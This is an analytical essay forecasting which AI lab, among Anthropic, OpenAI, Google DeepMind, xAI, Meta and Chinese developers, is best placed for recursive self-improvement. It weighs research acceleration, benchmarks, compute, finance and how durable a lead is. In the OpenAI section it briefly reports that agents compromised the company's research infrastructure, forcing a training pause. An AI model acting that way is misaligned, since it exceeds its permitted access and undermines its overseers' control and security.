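Greenblatt's experience supports this. He found that AI's taste and judgement were improving substantially more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks. His agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress on an AI research problem that experts had already worked on hard. The agents were poor at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. In April he thought that, at the pace of improvement he saw then, AI was at least several years from using expensive experiments as well as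 the best human researchers.

The sceptic also has an answer to the forecasters' record of underestimating AI. They were most wrong about mathematics, competitive programming and METR's software tasks, all of which have answers that a computer or an expert can check. They were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. Their surprise at progress on checkable tasks is a weak reason to expect a surprise in research that is expensive to test and hard to judge. One cannot count on a breakthrough to close the gap either, since Greenblatt thinks that advances big enough to break the trend in AI software engineering come about once a decade.

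This is a strong argument against treating a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 as close to certain. Recent gains in research taste weaken it, since Claude's suggestions for rescuing unproductive research sessions improved markedly in the five months to April 2026. The argument also has little force against the weaker meanings of RSI. Greenblatt points out that much AI progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast AI engineers with mediocre taste could still speed up a lab a great deal while people supplied the ideas.

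## Which lab is ahead now

Most forecasts of automated AI research give a date but don't name a company. Anthropic is the only lab where outsiders have measured an acceleration using internal data, which makes it the obvious candidate. However, OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have sped up just as much without outsiders being able to check.

### What would put a lab first

In the short run, the lab most likely to start a self-improvement loop is the one that gets the most useful research out of its AI. It needs an internal model that is good at research, which may not be the model it sells, and researchers who use it for much of their work. It also needs enough compute to run experiments on the extra ideas this produces. As long as AI is poor at choosing what to work on, the lab will also need people who can direct the agents.

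A lab can partly make up for weakness in one area with strength in another. Suppose two labs have equally good staff. AI gives the first a labour uplift of 10 and the second an uplift of 5, but the second has twice as much experiment compute. If labour and compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, the two labs do the same amount of research, since √(10 × 1) = √(5 × 2). If compute is a tighter bottleneck, with ρ at −0.4, the second lab does about a quarter more. A lab with more chips than Anthropic could therefore be ahead even if its researchers get much less help from AI.

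Good researchers still matter because AI is bad at inventing methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test in which models try to match the gains from a recent research paper they have never seen. In that paper's method, a model learns from its own previous mistakes. The best attempts by recent frontier models achieved 15% of the gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. The test covers only one paper, and it is demanding because it compares the models with people whose idea had already worked. But the result suggests that the lab with the best researchers still has an advantage.

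### Why public rankings are a weak guide

Small differences in how a test is run can change which lab comes first. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, in which models have to figure out how unfamiliar game-like puzzles work. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes the test's organizer, ARC Prize, which verified the result. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup Astra scored 70.3%, below the 79% that Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

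OpenAI had already raised GPT-5.6's score on this test by changing two settings. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed its history when it grew long. The standard setup is fairer for comparing models. But a lab's researchers will use whatever setup works best, so the adapted score may be closer to what Astra can do inside OpenAI. Neither score measures skill at AI research.

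Rankings based on users' votes are even less informative. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives ratings from Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. In March, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Under the usual formula for such ratings, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means it would win about 53% of the votes between them. xAI came second, although FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, from around the start of the year, had found no evidence that AI was accelerating xAI's research.

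The order also changes quickly. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* describes how OpenAI looked unstoppable in autumn 2025, then Google was seen as the leader, and by spring Anthropic had replaced it. Soon afterwards GPT-5.5 put OpenAI back among the leaders on important benchmarks. Some of these changes were about revenue and reputation, but they show that a lead at one release is a poor guide to which lab will lead at the next.

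Public tests also leave out labs' unreleased models and the computing power that labs can give them. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies use something like 10,000 times more compute to run their AIs than ordinary users do. Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026) does score models on a relevant skill, doing language-model research by themselves. But even a perfect ranking of models would not show how much of each lab's research its models do.

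### Anthropic

Anthropic focused early on coding agents. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the *AI 2027* timelines forecast, describes Anthropic as built around the idea that AI coding will make AI research take off. It ranks Anthropic first of five labs for model quality, talent and automation of its own research.

Anthropic also has stronger models than the ones it sells, and METR's estimate of the acceleration rose when it included the newest of them. METR's finding that the pace of progress had roughly doubled is the best evidence for putting Anthropic first, because there is nothing comparable for any other lab. METR did not simply repeat the company's own number, which was 1.5 times or more in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier, according to Mowshowitz.

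Anthropic's stated timetable is less useful. *Monday AI Radar 23*, an April 2026 newsletter, noted that the company considered itself on track to fully automate its research as soon as early 2027, about a year ahead of OpenAI. Claude led only 26% of that research in September, so Anthropic will almost certainly miss the early date, and the gap between the two timetables probably has more to do with optimism than with progress. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that when Claude "leads" a task, it can complete most of the work from a high-level prompt, but people still supervise it.

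Anthropic's clearest disadvantage is compute. FutureSearch ranked Anthropic last of the five labs on compute, just behind OpenAI, but did not expect the shortage to slow it much.

A more basic problem is that METR measured Anthropic's rate of progress, not its current position. A lab that starts behind can double its pace and only catch up. In spring 2026, Todd noted that Anthropic had been lagging on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and might simply have caught up.

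Public scores give some support to this. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top spot on the ECI (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If Anthropic had doubled its pace for a year while OpenAI kept to the old one, Anthropic would have gained a year's progress on OpenAI. Since the two are level, Anthropic must have started well behind or OpenAI must have sped up too, unless Anthropic's lead is in unreleased models or in skills the ECI doesn't measure. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's internal index includes more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on difficult mathematics. If so, Anthropic could be ahead in the skills that matter most for research even though the public index shows a tie.

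### OpenAI

OpenAI has set public deadlines for automating research. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. Fortune (2026) reports that the researcher would set its own questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

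OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, announced that the company had, by its own measurements, met the first deadline. It defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information in July that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

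This target is easy to meet because the phrase "under human direction" sets no limit on how much help the AI gets. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives newer figures from November, in which agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). OpenAI has therefore met the target as it defined it, but it does not yet have an AI that can be left to do several days of research unsupervised.

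OpenAI's researchers use AI heavily. By mid-August the median user in the research organization spent more than $600 a day on agents at public prices, or about $150,000 over a working year. A user at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000 a day, and by November top researchers' bills had reached $23,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It presumably also includes time agents spend on failed attempts.

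Other changes are stronger evidence that AI is helping OpenAI's research. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers who needed help with their experiments, because attendance had fallen as agents got better at troubleshooting. In August, OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. The company also had much more compute by then, so AI may explain only part of the increase.

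OpenAI's unreleased models have also solved famous mathematical problems. In May 2026 one of them disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. The company has since announced further results in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory. These results are strong evidence that OpenAI has powerful reasoning models before the public does, but weaker evidence of how well those models would do AI research, where testing an idea may require an expensive training run.

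The prominent researcher Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, to lead OpenAI's work on RSI, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). FutureSearch ranked OpenAI slightly ahead of Anthropic on compute, but was unsure whether all of OpenAI's computing deals would materialize.

The main weakness in OpenAI's case is that nobody outside the company has measured how much faster its models are improving. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than the activity figures suggest. High-level planning is still a tiny part of what its agents produce, and people decide which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI also lost research time in July and August, when it paused some training and tightened security after agents compromised its research infrastructure. Researchers moved much of the affected compute to other models, however.

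The two companies' published figures cannot settle which of them is ahead:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| How much research work AI does | Claude leads 26% (September 2026) | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday (August 2026) |
| Success on real work | 76% on the most open-ended problems (May 2026) | 46% on two-to-four-hour research tasks without help (November 2026) |
| Outside estimate of the pace of progress | About double the earlier pace | None |

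OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 76% aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and the rules for counting a success are different. Anthropic sorts its problems by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI sorts them by how long they would take a person. These categories don't match, since an open-ended problem can take 20 minutes and a well-defined one can take a week.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has the most resources. Its parent company designs its own chips, and FutureSearch ranks Google first for both compute and data. Google's AI system AlphaEvolve has already contributed to chip design and made Gemini's training slightly faster. If compute for experiments turns out to be the main limit on automated research, Google DeepMind could make more progress with a good research model than Anthropic could with an excellent one.

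Google's models have also been catching up. Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the ECI in October, level with Claude Fable 5.1. According to Mantell and Stewart, Google had not been so close to the frontier since February. Google also provides money and computing power to Discovery Loop, a start-up that plans to use its automated research system first to improve its own AI architectures.

The doubts are mostly about how Google DeepMind uses these advantages. FutureSearch had heard anecdotes that Google's staff hardly used coding agents, which it found odd for a company with such good programming tools. Those anecdotes are nearly a year old and may be outdated, since habits at OpenAI changed completely in less time. But in April *Monday AI Radar 23* judged that Google DeepMind made great models but wasn't quite keeping up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

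Google DeepMind has also been losing well-known researchers. Fortune (2026) reported in June that they were leaving in large numbers, many of them for OpenAI and Anthropic. David Silver, one of DeepMind's first employees and a leading expert on reinforcement learning, left to found his own company. Such losses matter more in the short run than later, because a lab depends on its researchers for good ideas until AI can supply them.

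Google DeepMind is therefore probably third, though its place is less certain than the other two. AlphaEvolve's published gains are small and date from 2025, and outsiders have no good estimate of how much AI speeds up the company's research today.

### xAI, Meta and the newcomers

xAI and Meta look further behind. FutureSearch placed them at the bottom for talent and automation of research, though it thought that xAI's small team might catch up quickly. Elon Musk said in March that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as xAI improved its Grok models. Any of the leading labs could have said the same.

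Developers of open-weight models also seem to be some way behind. On cybersecurity, the best open-weight model in October performed about as well as the top closed models from six or seven months earlier. The gap in AI research may be different, but six months is a long time if the leading labs' progress is accelerating.

Several new companies hope to overtake the established labs. Richard Socher's Recursive Superintelligence, for example, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI, and Discovery Loop is also betting on RSI directly. FutureSearch must therefore be wrong about these companies' investors when it concludes that people who invest in new labs do not believe in RSI. Its reasoning is presumably that a newcomer could never catch a leader whose AI was improving itself. These investors more likely believe that a new method could make up for a late start.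 This is possible, but a company without a strong model has no research agent to start the loop, unless it uses a competitor's.

### What forecasts and markets rank

Forecasts and prediction markets differ on which lab is ahead, largely because they cover different questions. None of the forecasts or markets below is about which lab will start recursive self-improvement first.

| Forecast | Date | What it ranks | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
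|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | August 2025 | First to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 18.2% | 21.2% | 34.6% |
| FutureSearch | around January 2026 | Best AI systems at the end of 2026 | First | Joint second | Joint second |
| Manifold | around May 2026 | First to 50% on ARC-AGI-3 | 26% | 32% | 23% |
| Solflare | June 2026 | Best coding model at the end of 2026 | 62% | 31% | 6% |

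Google DeepMind was the favourite to develop AGI first in Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), which collected the views of 61 forecasters. The question stays open until 2075, so it favours a company with the money and chips to stay in the race for decades. The Information reported around the end of 2025 that DeepMind was also the favourite in two play-money markets on Manifold. These forecasts are better evidence of lasting advantages than of which lab will be ahead in 2027.

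Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* is about a single benchmark, and very few people had traded on it. Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* is more relevant, because coding is the part of AI research that labs have automated most. But it is about the top score on LiveBench, a public benchmark, on one day. Its rules also bar anyone with inside information from trading, which is fairer to other traders but excludes the people who know most about the labs' unreleased models.

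FutureSearch's forecast is the most relevant to RSI because it includes how far each lab has automated its research. It ranks the five labs from 1 to 5 on model quality, data, compute, talent and research automation. Google has the best average rank, at 2.0, followed by Anthropic at 2.6 and OpenAI at 2.8. The author still picks Anthropic because he expects talent and automation to matter most. Anthropic's first place depends on that judgement. If those two factors count double, its average becomes 2.1 and Google's 2.3.

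That judgement is sensible for the short run. Anthropic had the least data of the five labs but one of the best models, which suggests that data is not decisive. But the forecast predates most of the 2026 evidence. Its author also shares some of the assumptions behind *AI 2027*, so the forecast should not count as independent support for them.

### How far one measurement can go

METR's work makes it much more likely that Anthropic is moving fast, but only somewhat more likely that it is moving faster than OpenAI. Suppose each lab's pace was equally likely to have risen by a factor of 1.3, 1.7, 2 or 2.5, independently of the other's. Before any measurement, there would be a 37.5% chance that Anthropic had sped up more than OpenAI and a 25% chance of a tie. If METR then found that Anthropic's factor was 2, the chance that Anthropic had sped up more would rise only to 50%, because OpenAI's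 factor could still be 2 or 2.5.

The real increase is probably even smaller. The labs use similar methods and hire from one another, so if AI turns out to have doubled the pace at one lab, that is a reason to expect a large speed-up at the others too. OpenAI's figures on agent use also support this.

Outsiders have little to go on except what the companies publish. In October, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described one report as "a rare look" at how companies are trying to build self-improving AI. Anthropic has encouraged its competitors to publish measures like its own, and OpenAI wants governments to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Until companies use the same measures, those that publish more will tend to appear further ahead.

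Anthropic is still the best single guess. It has the only measured acceleration, models at or near the top of the public rankings, and a long-standing focus on the kind of AI that speeds up research. OpenAI is close behind and could well be ahead, since the public evidence would look much the same if it were. Anthropic probably has no better than an even chance of being ahead of every rival. The current order matters less the later RSI begins. If it began in early 2027, the leader would probably be whichever lab has the best internal models today, but by the end of 2027 each lab will have had time to replace its models more than once.

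## Which lab has the longer-lasting advantages

If recursive self-improvement begins later than early 2027, or builds slowly, the labs will have time to copy one another's methods and hire one another's researchers. The advantage should then shift to whoever has the most chips, electricity and money. That would help Google DeepMind most, and it makes Anthropic's position less secure than the quality of its models would lead you to expect.

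Automating research makes compute more valuable. Suppose two labs have equally good models and staff, but one has 1.5 times as many chips. If labour and compute matter equally, the larger lab does √1.5, or about 1.2, times as much research while people do the work. Once AI does the research, the larger lab can run 1.5 times as many AI researchers and experiments, so it does 1.5 times as much research. Talented staff also become less of an advantage, because a lab can run as many copies of its best AI researcher as its chips allow.

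### How much compute each lab can use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the best public estimates of computing power, which are for the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines by how many 8-bit operations a chip can do compared with Nvidia's H100. The TPUv7, an AI chip designed by Google, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

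| Lab | Compute the lab uses (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Compute the parent company owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.3 to 2.2 | No parent; rents nearly all its compute |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0 to 2.5 | About 5.0 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.7 | No parent; rents nearly all its compute |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.6 | About 2.3 |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.6 | 0.55 to 0.7 | Mostly the same chips |

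OpenAI's estimated lead over Google DeepMind in compute is small enough that either could have been ahead. The estimates differ from FutureSearch's ranking from about the same time, which put xAI second for compute and OpenAI fourth. FutureSearch marked OpenAI and Anthropic down for relying on other companies' chips. For research, though, access to chips matters more than ownership, at least as long as the owner keeps providing them.

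Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but their AI labs get only part of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Google had 5.0 million H100-equivalents, of which DeepMind used 1.6 million. About 3.4 million of Google's total were installed and running, half for its cloud business and half for everything else, including search and advertising. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's work took 35% of the cloud half, mainly to run Gemini for businesses, and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. Google has disclosed only the even split. The 35% and 57% figures are largely guesses, and DeepMind's true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

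The figure for Anthropic starts from OpenAI's claim, in a memo to investors, that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and OpenAI had 1.9. OpenAI had an obvious reason to understate Anthropic's capacity, but Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, which suggests an even larger gap. Anthropic's chips are cheaper, though, and much of its growth may have come late in the year. One Amazon site in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s, so a total above 1 million is plausible.

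### Research and serving customers

All these totals include the chips used to serve customers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research (including training) and customers in 2025, which left about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research. Anthropic spent more than half of its compute budget on research and training. If its share was 60%, it had about 710,000 H100-equivalents for research, and OpenAI had 1.2 times as much research compute as Anthropic, compared with nearly 1.5 times as much total compute. Google's accounts weakly suggest that DeepMind used around 1 million for research. The three labs were therefore close enough that different guesses about these shares could change their order.

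A lab that saw a feedback loop starting could also move chips from customers to research. OpenAI could have doubled its research compute by serving no customers, but it would have lost the revenue that pays for the chips. Anthropic has the same problem, and it may also be unable to switch some of its chips to research, because about a tenth of its compute in 2025 ran Claude on its partners' own platforms.

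Google had more room to shift computing power to its AI lab. By Epoch AI's central estimates, it used about 700,000 H100-equivalents for advertising, recommendations and other internal work outside DeepMind. It could have lent some of these to DeepMind without breaking commitments to cloud customers. That work also earns money, but because of its size, Google could give up part of it for a few months far more easily than OpenAI could stop selling ChatGPT.

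### How fast the gap is closing

Anthropic has been catching up with OpenAI in compute spending. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), puts OpenAI's growth at 3x per year. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly $40 billion at an annual rate. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in all of 2026, so it is probably still ahead, but by much less than in 2025.

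The labs' plans for data-centre capacity point the same way. Anthropic's figures come from Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint*, and OpenAI's mostly from Epoch AI:

| End of year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.4 gigawatts |
| 2026 | 5 to 6 (outside forecasts) | 5 |
| 2027 | "low double-digit" (internal forecast) | 9.5 |
| 2028 | | more than 15 |
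| 2030 | 30 (plan) | |

Newer chips do more work per watt, so Epoch AI expects computing power to grow about fourfold in 2026. That would give OpenAI around 7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic 5 to 6 million. OpenAI's largest advantage is in its plans for 2030, which will make no difference to a self-improvement loop that starts in 2027.

Plans like these often slip. Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that both companies have been looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts while they wait for gigawatt-scale projects. About 40 such sites would supply one gigawatt. Power is scarce as well. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* that Anthropic took over another company's orders for 1.7 gigawatts of generators. These generators could run about a third of the capacity Anthropic planned for the end of 2026. They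 cost about as much as it spends on compute in a month, so a lab will readily pay that price to get its chips running sooner.

Money looks like less of a constraint for now. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its November IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. It already had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Together, these sums would pay for more than five years of compute at the present rate, but only about a year and a half if spending kept quadrupling every year and no revenue came in. In practice, Anthropic earned about twice what it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026.

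Anthropic also relies on borrowing backed by its future payments. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $34.5 billion loan to a separate company that buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the loan if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected part but wanted 8.5% on the unprotected part. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, which seems right while revenue is rising. If revenue stalled, the same contracts would become a heavy burden. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts Anthropic's total commitments at $542–567 billion, while Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion.

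### Google's chips and cash

Google pays less for computing power than its rivals. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that an hour on a TPUv7 costs 44% less than an hour on a comparable Nvidia chip. Google also avoids paying a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that the two savings together cut Google's costs by more than half, so Google can buy at least twice as much research compute as OpenAI for the same money.

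Google also has more money. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026) gives Google's planned capital spending for 2026 as $175–185 billion. That covers more than AI, but it is over three times OpenAI's compute budget. TPU production is rising quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

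But many of those chips are for Anthropic. Google's cloud business had over $460 billion in backlogged orders by spring, and the company expected to devote just over half of its AI compute to the cloud in 2026. DeepMind can't use the chips that Google rents to competitors. Google seems to have decided that this is a good trade, and some industry observers think Google has lost confidence in DeepMind this year. DeepMind therefore gets only part of the benefit of Google's chip supply. If RSI looked close, Google could keep more of its new chips for DeepMind as they arrived.

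The advantage should grow with time. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the world's supply of chips, mostly by taking a larger share of it. At the end of 2025, they had 15–20% of all operating AI compute. If the two labs quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. Well before then, they would find it hard to keep growing faster than chip production. A company that designs its own chips and gets them before anyone else would then be in a much better position than one that rents chips.

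### Renting from rivals

Amazon and Google will supply 11 of the 14.8 gigawatts that Anthropic arranged in the 11 months to September, according to *IPO前的军备竞赛* (龙玥, 2026), a Chinese article based on an analysis by The Information. Both companies, like Microsoft, also invest in Anthropic, pay for its models and compete with it in AI. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these partners could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its strategy from its orders.

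Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares, so they can't simply vote to change its plans. Their power comes from controlling its supply of compute. SpaceX may be the least dependable supplier because it owns a competing lab. It has agreed to provide up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, but either side can cancel the original contract with 90 days' notice. The first data centre in the deal, Colossus 1, has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

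Google is unlikely to suddenly cut off Anthropic's computing capacity in the near term, because it would lose a very large customer, reduce the value of its own stake in Anthropic and perhaps have to honour its guarantees on data centres built for the company. The risk grows if RSI makes a chip worth more for a supplier's own research than it earns in rent. The supplier could then slow Anthropic's growth without breaking a contract, by declining to sell it any more capacity.

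Anthropic is trying to reduce the risk by setting up its own data centres, with $125.2 billion of lease payments over five years. It has also built software that moves work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. OpenAI is somewhat less exposed because, besides Microsoft, Amazon and Google, it rents from Oracle and CoreWeave, which don't compete with it to build frontier models.

### How long a lead lasts

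Suppose a follower is on the same path as the leader, three calendar months behind, when the leader's research speeds up fourfold. Three months later, the leader has made 12 months of normal progress and the follower has just reached the point where the leader sped up. The follower is now 12 months of normal progress behind, up from three. From then on, both labs move at four times the normal pace, so the gap stays at 12 months of normal progress.

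The follower still has what the leader had three months ago, but the leader's models are now better by a year's worth of normal progress. That could matter a great deal if they can do things that no other lab's models can. If the pace rose to eight times normal, the gap would grow to 24 months of normal progress. If the easy gains ran out and both labs returned to the normal pace, it would shrink back to three.

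If the follower's own research keeps up with the leader's, and copying closes a third of the remaining gap every quarter, the gap falls from 12 months of normal progress to 8 after one quarter, 5.3 after two and about 3.6 after three. The lower limit depends on how quickly the leader's work gets out. If new methods take a month to leak, copying alone leaves the follower a month behind, which is four months of normal progress at the fourfold pace.

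The follower can overtake the leader if it has more compute, but not by copying alone. If its extra chips let it move at five times the normal pace while the leader moved at four, it would gain three months of normal progress every quarter and close the original 12-month gap in a year, even without copying. A three-month lead is therefore worth a lot if the most important events happen within a few months, and much less if the loop takes years to build up.

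The real gap may be about this size. Since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights have been about four months behind the best closed ones. Mantell and Stewart report that this gap has widened slightly. By the same reasoning, at four times the normal pace, a four-month lead would become 16 months of normal progress. The gap between the leading closed labs is probably smaller, but outsiders can't measure it because the labs don't release all their models.

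### Ways to catch up

A follower can learn from a leader in several ways, and most of them still leave it short of something:

| Route | What the follower gets | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs | Many of the stronger model's skills, cheaply | Access to the model, and a way to go beyond it |
| Published methods | Ideas that work | The details that the leader left out |
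| Hired researchers | Unpublished know-how and judgement | The leader's code, data and chips |
| A stolen training recipe | The leader's method in full | Enough compute to repeat the training |
| Stolen weights | The finished model | Enough compute to run many copies |
| A released model used as a researcher | Research labour as good as what the leader sells | Chips, and a leader willing to sell it |

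OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models by training on their outputs. OpenAI also hides its reasoning models' full chains of thought, partly to make distillation harder. Distillation works best for copying skills that are visible in a model's answers. It is less useful for learning how to train a better model than the original, which a self-improvement loop must do repeatedly.

Hiring will probably matter less as automation advances. A researcher who leaves Anthropic for Google today brings years of experience with what works. If AI agents ran most of the experiments, any one employee would know only a small part of the results.

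Theft could immediately close the largest gap. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American lab trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps even the weights. But a lab that stole the model and had only a tenth of the leader's compute could run only a tenth as many AI researchers and experiments, so it would start falling behind again straight away unless it could keep stealing.

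Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the study of how labs substitute compute for labour, argues that a follower could overtake the leader by using the leader's own models. In his example, OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A competitor could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. OpenAI would have to stop GPT-8 from helping competitors, which is hard because a request to speed up training code looks much the same whoever sends it. Whitfill doubts that anyone has shown how OpenAI could do this, legally or technically.

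Whitfill's argument is clearer about how a follower could catch up than about how it could get ahead. OpenAI would also have GPT-8, would have had it for longer, and would have the unpublished methods that produced it. To reach GPT-9 first, the follower would need more chips, better researchers or a greater willingness to take risks. The argument is therefore strongest for a rich follower. Google, with more compute and a weaker model, could gain a great deal if a competitor sold it first-rate AI researchers, while a start-up with a few thousand chips would gain much less.

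### Keeping the best model inside

The simplest reply to Whitfill is that the leader can keep GPT-8 for its own research and sell a weaker model, or a narrow one that is no good at AI research. It can also limit how much any customer uses, which it may want to do anyway if its own AI researchers need the chips. Anthropic already has an internal model that it doesn't plan to release.

Secrecy lengthens the delay before a follower can copy the leader. In the earlier example, if the leader used each model for two months before selling it, a follower that relied on buying the model would stay at least eight months of normal progress behind at the fourfold pace. But secrecy doesn't stop theft, and may encourage it by making the hidden model more valuable. It also doesn't slow a competitor that makes the same discoveries independently.

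The main cost of withholding a lab's best model is lost revenue. Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it needs income of that size to pay for its compute. If it sold only old models while OpenAI sold its newest, customers would leave. A lab can afford to withhold its best model only if its second-best is still competitive, or if it expects to benefit from the advantage before its money runs out. Google can afford to do this the longest, because search and advertising would continue to pay for its chips.

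Anthropic appears to be betting that the loop matters more than any single product. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as making "closing the loop", meaning RSI, the core of the business plan, and as warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos questions the belief behind this bet. In DW's *Why Anthropic has the edge over OpenAI in IPO race* (2026), he calls it "dubious" that whoever reaches human-level AI first will win everything. His doubt is reasonable if the loop is slow, but less convincing if progress speeds up to many times its usual pace, because the leader could then pull far ahead within a few months.

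### xAI and Meta

xAI has the chips to be a serious contender but has been renting many of them out. Colossus 1 accounted for about half of the computing power xAI had at the end of 2025, and the company now leases all of it to Anthropic. It is also expanding its second site, Colossus 2, to a planned 1.4 million H100-equivalents, part of which Anthropic rents as well. Money is not the obstacle, since SpaceX raised $75 billion from its own share sale in June. The likeliest explanation is that xAI's research can't yet make good use of so much compute, or at least not as good as Anthropic's rent. SpaceX could take chips back for xAI if that changed, which makes xAI more dangerous as a late entrant than as an early one.

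Meta appears to have a stronger claim, but its AI lab shares computing power with the rest of the company. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg has promised the lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Meta also uses large AI models to choose the posts and advertisements that people see, and this business brings in most of its revenue. Epoch AI guesses that the lab gets about half of Meta's compute, with a plausible range from a third to four-fifths.

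Having plenty of compute per researcher helps when people do the research, and it would help more if AI systems did the research instead. Meta doesn't yet have a leading model to do that work. It could buy research agents from another lab or hope that its highly paid new staff build a better model. Either would take time, so Meta probably won't be ready if recursive self-improvement begins in 2027, but it might be if that happens in 2029.

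### Chinese developers

Chinese labs have also started to talk about self-improvement. At a state-backed technology forum in March, Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, predicted that "self-evolution" would be AI's most important trend in the coming year. She said there was already a practical path to it (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*).

Their models are good enough to make this believable. Chinese developers produce many of the strongest downloadable models, which are only about four months behind the closed frontier on general ability. Compute is the bigger difficulty, because American export controls restrict their access to the most advanced chips and they have less money to spend on the chips they can get. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *Leading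 AI companies*. Epoch AI's estimates of compute use cover only American labs so far, so the size of the gap in H100-equivalents is unclear.

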